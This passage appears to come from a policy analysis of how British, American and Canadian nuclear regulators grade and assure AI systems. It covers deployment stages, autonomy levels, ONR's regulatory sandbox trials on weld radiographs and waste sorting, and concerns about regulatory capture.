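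The ratings leave out how often failures occur, because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to determine. That is acceptable for an initial sorting, but the safety case still has to cover frequency. Choosing a row can also be difficult before the hazard analysis is complete. A cautious duty holder could start with the higher rating and reduce it if the analysis supports that.

Adelard lists further factors that could raise or lower the risk:

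- how easily other systems or operators can control a failure and recover from it
- how much incorrect output the wider system can tolerate
- the type of model, the complexity of its output and the architecture around it
- the data, the method of learning and the need for updates
- changes in the people who use it, such as less awareness of the plant's condition

It does not combine these factors into a score, and it rejects discrete levels of assurance challenge. The difficulty of assurance depends on how well people can understand and test a particular model, and it may change as methods improve. This is a good objection to the 2021 grid, which would give a short list of readable rules and a large neural network the same level if they offered the same advice. But a duty holder needs some idea of what ONR will expect before it spends money on a project. A few broad bands, with stated reasons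 for moving a component up or down, would probably be more useful than a rigid grid or no levels.

### Four stages of deployment

The route map groups possible applications into four stages, so that the industry can gain experience with simpler and less critical systems first.

| Stage | Examples | What the duty holder has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | Maintenance predictions; a tool that draws attention to particular alarms; a chat assistant | The component cannot interfere with safety functions, and its failures do not put undue stress on safety systems |
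| 2. Safety-related risk that the wider system can bound | Control within hard limits; a learned trip function with a conventional backup | Monitors or people catch failures with high confidence, and the component is reliable enough for a modest claim |
| 3. Some safety-related risk that is hard to bound | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto | The consequences are tolerable, for example because there is a safe state, and the system can recover |
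| 4. Safety-critical but constrained | A critical component under effective human supervision | The benefits justify the remaining risk, and the restrictions on the component make it trustworthy enough |

At the fourth stage, Adelard expects duty holders to favour models that people can understand, even if other models perform better. It also recognises that the restrictions could become so strict that the component has no advantage over conventional equipment.

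The route map sets no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. It proposes research on all four at once, with lessons from early systems informing later ones. Some conditions would be sensible. Before moving to the second stage, the industry could check whether its hazard analyses had predicted the failures that occurred in the first. Before the third, it could compare the number of failures that monitors caught with the number they were supposed to catch. Before the fourth, it would need evidence that a learned monitor and the model it checks rarely fail together. Without such conditions, a few years of maintenance tools running without incident could be mistaken for evidence that AI can be put in charge of something critical.

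Adelard's eleven research priorities begin with a survey of what licensees, manufacturers and suppliers want to deploy. This should come first because it would show which other questions are urgent. The next two priorities are an agreed set of assurance principles, and techniques for autonomy up to limited control. Four concern the technology: how its risks change over time, how to monitor it, how to manage its learning data, and what to do where testing is inadequate. Three concern people: how operators can detect errors, what skills and attitudes they need, and what explainability should mean in nuclear operations. The last is a catalogue of AI faults and matching guide words. Research on how operators detect errors matters most for grading, because the low rating for advice depends on people noticing when the advice is wrong.

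Progress has been slow. The 2021 review allowed one to two years for the first phase of work and three to ten for the last, in which control-room systems might become justifiable. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase. It lists slow regulatory change, a shortage of experts and incidents that damage confidence in AI among the possible obstacles.

### The joint paper and the American levels

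The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC also sorts AI systems by autonomy and the significance of failure, but into only four regions. Failures in regions one and two have little or no direct effect on safety or security. In region one, the AI informs a person's decision, and in region two it acts with much less human involvement. Failures in regions three and four could have a significant effect. In region three, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, as with a tool that helps design or maintain a safety system. In region four, which might include AI-optimised control and protection, people may not have time to verify the output before it is acted on.

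This use of time is the scheme's best feature. Advice that an engineer can study for a week is very different from advice that an operator has to follow within a minute, but both would count as "advice" under Adelard's autonomy levels.

The joint paper also shows how a failure in region one can affect safety indirectly. In its example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, causing more reactor trips and extra demands on the safety systems. Adelard puts maintenance predictions in its first stage, so a duty holder claiming "minimal risk" would have to rule out this kind of effect.

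The two schemes differ more over design tools. Adelard's first stage includes a chat assistant that generates safety documents, though Adelard warns that unchecked outputs could have significant consequences. The joint paper would assign region three to a tool that helps design a safety system. That seems safer, because a design error can stay hidden for years and affect every reactor that uses the design.

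The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, has a scale of five levels:

- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI assists people in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: AI makes decisions and acts under human oversight.
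- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The levels mix autonomy with consequence. Level 2 involves a larger role for the machine than Level 1, but it also involves a possible effect on safety, as do Levels 3 and 4. A robot that cleans an office by itself therefore has no obvious place on the scale. The joint paper avoids this problem by using separate axes for autonomy and consequence.

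None of these schemes requires a regulator to accept anything. The joint paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the others. An American approval might help a British duty holder as a precedent, but ONR could still want its own assessment.

### Gaps in the American rules

The NRC has also examined whether its existing rules allow for the use of AI, in a study carried out by the Southwest Research Institute. According to the NRC, the study began in June 2023, led to a report in October 2024 and covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the researchers started with the guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, they asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow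 that, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. They then looked for conflicts in the regulations.

The reviewers found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven. The largest group of gaps concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where guides often imply that a person does the work. Other guides did not explain how to evaluate a calculation made with AI, or how operators' training should change. Most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. They rarely prescribe how to do a calculation, but they do call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness.

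Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, as saying that the regulations are "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". This is close to the British finding of 2021 that the principles were strong but the guidance needed work. Flexibility is not enough in either country, because a rule that never mentions AI may permit it without giving inspectors any way to tell a good application from a bad one.

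The study recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and AI calculations and predictions. It also suggested learning from other federal agencies and running a pilot programme. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred options such as a desk guide for staff, interim guidance or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It was less keen on new regulations, rewriting the guides one by one, relying on AI standards or changing nothing. Each subject area would choose its own form of guidance, starting with topics such as online monitoring. This is practical, but two areas could treat the same degree of autonomy differently.

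The NRC has also tested its approach in a tabletop exercise on condition monitoring with machine learning. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked with it on the exercise and presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Industry had asked for something more collaborative, and Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records a request for regulatory sandboxes on safety-related uses. The agency held another workshop on regulatory and technical questions in September 2026. Later that month, an executive order required it to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, but the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

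For Canada, the joint paper lists documents as a starting point, including the CNSC's REGDOC-2.5.2 on reactor design and a national standard on cyber security. It suggests that an operator in any of the three countries identify the closest existing standards, analyse what they do not cover, and add measures for the remaining risk.

### An adviser that operators always follow

Suppose a control-room tool reads the alarms and recommends a response, and a wrong response could significantly affect safety. The tool cannot act by itself. Operators have to accept each recommendation, and they have accepted all of the last 400.

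Operators who accept all 400 of a tool's recommendations have not necessarily stopped checking them, since the tool could be perfect. But if 2% of its recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of 400 correct ones in a row is only about 0.03%, so the operators have almost certainly accepted some bad advice. After 50 recommendations, the chance of no errors would be 36%, and full acceptance would be very weak evidence that the operators had stopped checking.

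If the operators never reject a wrong recommendation, they act on bad advice 2% of the time, just as if the tool were connected directly to the plant. The schemes handle this with varying success:

| Scheme | Nominal grade | Effect of operators always accepting |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's 2021 grid | Level 3 | None, because the grid makes no adjustment for over-reliance; treating the tool as automation would give level 4 |
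| Adelard's autonomy levels | Advice | The tool no longer fits the definition if operators do not review its suggestions |
| Adelard's route map | Low for autonomy, but high for consequence if errors are plausible | The route map warns that an adviser can pose a high risk by misleading operators |
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | Region three if there is time to check | The paper warns that complete trust bypasses human verification, but the region depends on whether a check is possible |
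| NRC's levels | Level 2 | Nobody really vets the advice, but a person still carries it out, so no level fits well |

The route map comes closest to the right answer, although it gives no rule for cases where its two ratings disagree. In those cases, the duty holder should use the higher one. The American gap study would probably not flag this tool as conflicting with rules that assume human action, because a person still presses the button.

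Operators, like any other supervisor, should get no credit for catching the adviser's errors until a simulator trial has measured how many they catch. Until then, the duty holder should grade the adviser as if it acted by itself. Suppliers might object, with some justification, that this treats an adviser as harshly as a controller, since carrying out a response by hand takes time and the operator may notice that the plant is not reacting as expected. The trial would also measure this benefit, and good results would justify a lower grade. If the results are poor, the duty holder could restrict the adviser to responses that would be safe even if they were wrong.

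## What ONR's trials with industry showed

ONR has twice worked through specific AI proposals with industry in a regulatory sandbox, without anyone applying for permission to use them. In both trials, regulators and engineers drafted parts of a mock safety case and looked for where the argument failed.

### The pilot of 2023

The pilot grew out of an expert panel that ONR helped convene in March 2022. Members proposed uses of AI, scored them and chose two. According to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), the government gave ONR and the Environment Agency £170,950 for the work. An industry forum on control and instrumentation paid Adelard to write the mock cases. Contributors included EDF Energy, Sellafield, Rolls-Royce and several universities.

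The pilot's final report, ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes how the mock cases worked. Adelard began with a claim that the whole system, including the AI, is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Supporting this claim meant showing that the requirements were adequately defined, and that the system met them at the start and would still meet them later. Participants chose four topics for each application and examined them in smaller workshops.

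The first application was finding defects in plant structures before the structures fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect about 90% of these defects. An AI system could only recommend extra places to inspect, or it could also decide that some places need no inspection. If it wrongly excluded a place that had a defect, nobody would look for the defect there.

The participants could make a reasonable case for first using the AI as an adviser, on equipment with no safety significance. They could not say how uncertain the AI's output was, so they could not tell whether it erred on the safe side. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main safety argument for the most safety-significant structures, though it might help engineers understand their safety margins. The group also thought it would be hard to train the AI to recognise a failed camera or lamp,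 and wanted conventional equipment to detect those failures.

One unusual suggestion from the trials was that the expert panels that decide what to do about defects could include a member who represents the AI system. This might work well if that member also had to present the system's known weaknesses, but otherwise they would just be its advocate.

The second application was a glovebox, a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Robotic arms would take over the work. Either a person would control them remotely while the AI helped prevent collisions, or the AI would do the whole job under remote supervision. The main hazards were a leak of radioactive material and injury to the operator.

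Participants did not think anyone could currently put a reliability figure on the AI component. They avoided needing one by changing the box so that its containment could withstand the greatest force the arms could exert in any fault, which means a wrong movement cannot break it. This argument is similar to the one for capped coolant flow, and it was probably the pilot's most convincing result. It suits new equipment better than old because some of these controls would be hard to add to an existing plant, as ONR and the Environment Agency accept.

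Learning in service was more of a problem, because the group thought it might challenge the guidance on licence conditions 22 (modifications) and 24 (operating instructions). Operators would struggle to write fixed instructions for a system whose behaviour keeps changing. The group recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification. It also found a possible gap in good practice for examining, maintaining and testing AI systems.

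Many of the pilot's recommendations have come up already, such as comparing AI with conventional alternatives and introducing it in phases. A stricter recommendation is that the analyst should assume a failure probability of 1 for the AI where its failure could have significant consequences. The risk calculation then includes only the protection provided by the other barriers.

The rule is a sensible default, but a site that installed a better defect detector could not count the improvement in its risk figures. It would have to justify buying the detector on other grounds, such as lower radiation doses to inspectors. A probability of 1 is also more pessimistic than the evidence requires for a narrow task with plentiful test data.

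### The second trial

ONR won £261,028 from a government fund for a second trial, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026 (ONR, 2025). Its bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), proposed speeding up the safe use of AI and moving gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater consequences. The Environment Agency took part again, joined by HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Participants also learned from AMLAS, a University of York framework for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

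ONR published the results in *Regulatory sandboxing* on 1 May 2026. The trial covered only image-based components that perform a single task, learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. This made the discussion more manageable but left out the hardest kinds of AI. For both applications, the detailed workshops covered the requirements for the component, whether it met them, how to monitor and revalidate it, and how people would work with it.

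### Reading weld radiographs

Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, proposed a system for reading radiographs of welds. At present a radiographer looks for pores, lack of fusion and other defects that could lead to a leak of radioactive material. In the proposed system, one AI component would separate radiographs with defects from clear ones, and another would identify which defects need action. The radiographer would review every radiograph with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the rest.

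The target, which is the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this takes a test on 29 independent defects with no misses, or 46 with one miss allowed. If the target applies to the two components together, each has to do better than 90%. For example, if each component passes on 95% of the actionable defects it receives, the two together pass on about 90%.

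Sampling the cleared films might reveal a serious decline in the AI's performance, but it will catch few individual misses. If the AI misses ten actionable defects and the radiographer checks one cleared film in 20, the radiographer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them.

The partners were developing the system in-house, and had trained and tested its models only on images of defects. Such a test can show how many defects the models miss, but not how many films of sound welds they would flag. A model that flagged every film would miss no defects, but it would save the radiographer no time. This seems a more immediate problem than anything in the SAPs, and the developers can fix it fairly easily, because good manufacturing produces plenty of sound welds.

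Real defects are scarce for the same reason. ONR advised developers to decide at the start whether they could use synthetic data or data from other applications. It also wanted them to choose the balance between missed defects and false alarms explicitly when writing the requirements. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new power station.

### Sludge and mixed waste

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which is decommissioning Britain's older reactor sites, brought two waste tasks.

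In the first trial, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge. A neural network traces how each drop changes shape, and established calculations turn this into a measure of how runny the sludge is. The system then advises how far to fill a storage skip, and qualified staff decide. A wrong reading could lead them to overfill a skip or waste space in it. Sellafield has estimated the potential savings at £100 million to £500 million.

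The developers had not yet assembled any training data. They expected to film materials with known properties on a test rig, which would at least provide reliable labels. Their preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. A component that characterises two-thirds of drops correctly on average would not meet this target, because even if its errors were independent, it would get fewer than two right in about a quarter of the sets. Drops of the same sludge filmed under the same lamp will probably produce related errors, so the duty holder should test whole sets.

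The second task is sorting intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and cheaper to dispose of. AI would identify particular items by sight, a step now done manually, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The main hazard is putting waste in the wrong category. The manual process has produced no such errors, and the developers want to match that record with a faster process. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items.

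The gamma detector makes an 80% detection rate less alarming, but how much it helps depends on which items the AI is looking for. If the AI picks low-level items out of intermediate-level waste, a missed item stays in a more secure store than it needs, which costs money. If it picks intermediate-level items out of low-level waste, a missed item could go to the wrong place without reaching the detector. An inspector should therefore ask whether the detector checks every item or only those the AI selects.

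"No errors" is also a difficult target to demonstrate. Even sorting 10,000 independent items correctly would show only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence.

ONR suggested using early operation to measure missed items and false identifications, under strict controls that the operator could relax as evidence accumulates. This is good advice for sorting, because staff can re-examine the waste before it leaves. Operators would have to design this flexibility into the facility from the start. The regulators also warned that staff could lose the skills they need when the AI is unavailable.

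ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approach for either application would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether either one is safe enough depends on the detailed design. The trial did not assign a safety class to any of the systems. In some cases the AI did not play a significant role in the operation, so other steps reduced the effect of its failures. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about how the partners had arranged their checks than about how far the AI can be trusted.

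### What changed between the trials

| Issue | 2023 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Participants thought no numerical claim for the AI was possible | Industry set performance targets, but the trial did not convert them into reliability claims |
| Learning in service | Participants recommended locking the algorithm | Every component was fixed from the start |
| Later changes | Assume that old training data are inadequate after a move to a new operation | Assess each change and decide how much to revalidate |
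| Human role | The system reaches a safe state by itself, then gives people time to decide | People make the final decision or check a sample |
| Good practice | Limited | Emerging, but without extensive use to validate it |

Most of the difficulties fall under a few groups of SAPs, although neither report goes through the SAPs by code. In both trials, it was hard to demonstrate reliability (ERL), divide work between people and machines (EHF), and keep a safety case valid after a change (SC.7). The glovebox trial also raised questions about containment and safe states, which hardly arise for a program that reads films.

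By the second trial, participants judged the whole system rather than the AI alone, and nobody proposed a component that would keep learning in service, so both matters were largely settled in practice. It was still unclear how to write adequate requirements. ONR acknowledged in the second report that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point.

The regulators did not ask for new safety assessment principles in either trial. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency wanted guidance and good practice, starting with high-level principles for AI and case studies. In 2026, ONR concluded that Britain's goal-setting approach suits AI. ONR is also preparing a handbook on how to run a sandbox, due by the end of 2026, but it will not cover how much evidence an inspector should expect for a weld classifier.

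ONR's bid also proposed exploring a "regulatory readiness" framework, which would give duty holders an early indication of how ready a proposed use was for approval. Its criteria might include known failure modes and independent safeguards. The final report leaves wider frameworks of this kind for later work. The delay is worthwhile because duty holders could easily come to see a readiness score as a promise of approval.

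### How much weight the trials can bear

Both reports state that their findings are not formal regulatory positions. ONR granted no permission through either trial, and a separate team will assess any future application. The safety cases were mock-ups, and the examples ranged from a proposed glovebox to a sorting system with a measured detection rate. The industrial partners had limited input into the second report because the timetable was short.

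ONR said in its announcement that the project "demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely", which the report does not support. Finding no fundamental obstacle in a few workshops is a reason to continue development, but it is much weaker than showing that a system is safe.

No application was rejected outright in either nuclear trial, although participants revised several. Before the pilot, the Civil Aviation Authority had warned ONR to expect failures, because many applications in its own sandbox had not succeeded. Industry may simply have chosen sensible proposals, but the trials provide little evidence that the process would reject a poor one.

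### AI already in use

ONR reports few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions. The qualified ultrasonic inspection at Ringhals is one of the clearest. Other uses are less directly involved in plant operation. In November 2024, for example, the American utility PG&E announced that it was installing a document search tool from the company Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon plant in California.

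According to Hall, in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, ONR has tested using language models to simplify its guidance, preserve the knowledge of inspectors who leave and find information in safety case documents, but inspectors still make the decisions.

Plans for direct control are much more ambitious. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a system meant to manage reactors from design to decommissioning (Zaremba, 2026, *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*). The system is still a plan, so it provides no operating experience for a British safety case.

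### An observatory for nuclear AI

Sandboxes cover only the uses that companies choose to bring to them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) argues that AI is spreading through nuclear work faster than anyone is documenting it. One of its examples is ChatOPG, an assistant that Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft. Verma and Williams worry that generative AI could affect safety indirectly, by making people less careful when they analyse data or write technical reports.

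One proposal is for an international observatory that would survey researchers, operators, regulators and students every year and publish the results. It would also hold workshops that include members of the public, and a confidential board might review uses that companies cannot disclose. A second proposal is that people declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work.

Verma and Williams's description of the sector as adopting AI largely without governance is too harsh for Britain, where existing licence conditions already apply to AI. The proposed observatory would still fill a gap, because a licensee might never mention an ordinary writing assistant to ONR, even if engineers use it to draft a hazard analysis. A voluntary survey would miss some of these uses, so the declarations may be the more valuable half of the proposal.

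### Whether ONR is too close to industry

Verma and Williams also warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They attribute it to too little separation between the two and recommend building up AI skills within independent bodies. Their warning applies to ONR's sandboxes, although they were not writing about those trials. The government funded the second trial partly to promote growth, and ONR's launch slides show that industry leads drove the selection of participants.

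Adelard wrote ONR's reviews of AI regulation, and in 2023 the industry forum paid it to write the mock cases. The same firm's ideas can therefore influence both the regulator's approach and the industry's cases. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few firms know both nuclear safety and machine learning.

ONR has several replies. It states in its launch slides that a sandbox is not a short cut, a way to change regulation or an endorsement of a product. In response to a freedom of information request, ONR (2026) said it had published an open invitation to take part and that everyone who responded was invited to the launch meeting. It released the slides, the funding proposal and an attendance list, but withheld personal data, detailed costs and some information about its partners. In its corporate plan for 2026–27, ONR says that independent decisions will always be central to its purpose.

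Talking early also helps because engineers can change a glovebox cheaply while it is still a drawing, and inspectors can learn about a technology before they have to judge it. Ramchurn, Neff and colleagues, academics who responded to a government consultation on a broader sandbox, considered the method helpful if it is properly designed and its risks are managed.

In the wider political debate, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone accuse the government of playing down safety risks in its drive to deregulate nuclear power, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. In November 2026, regulators and industry leaders sent the Chancellor their first joint reply to a call for cultural change, according to ONR's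 *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026).

Assigning a separate team to formal decisions is a safeguard, but it does not fully address the concern. That team will probably look to earlier sandboxes for ideas of good practice, because there is so little else to use. ONR could reduce the risk by publishing the mock cases in full, recording participants' unresolved objections, and paying someone independent to argue against each proposal. These steps would matter more if industry paid for future sandboxes, or ran its own and invited regulators to contribute, both of which ONR is considering.
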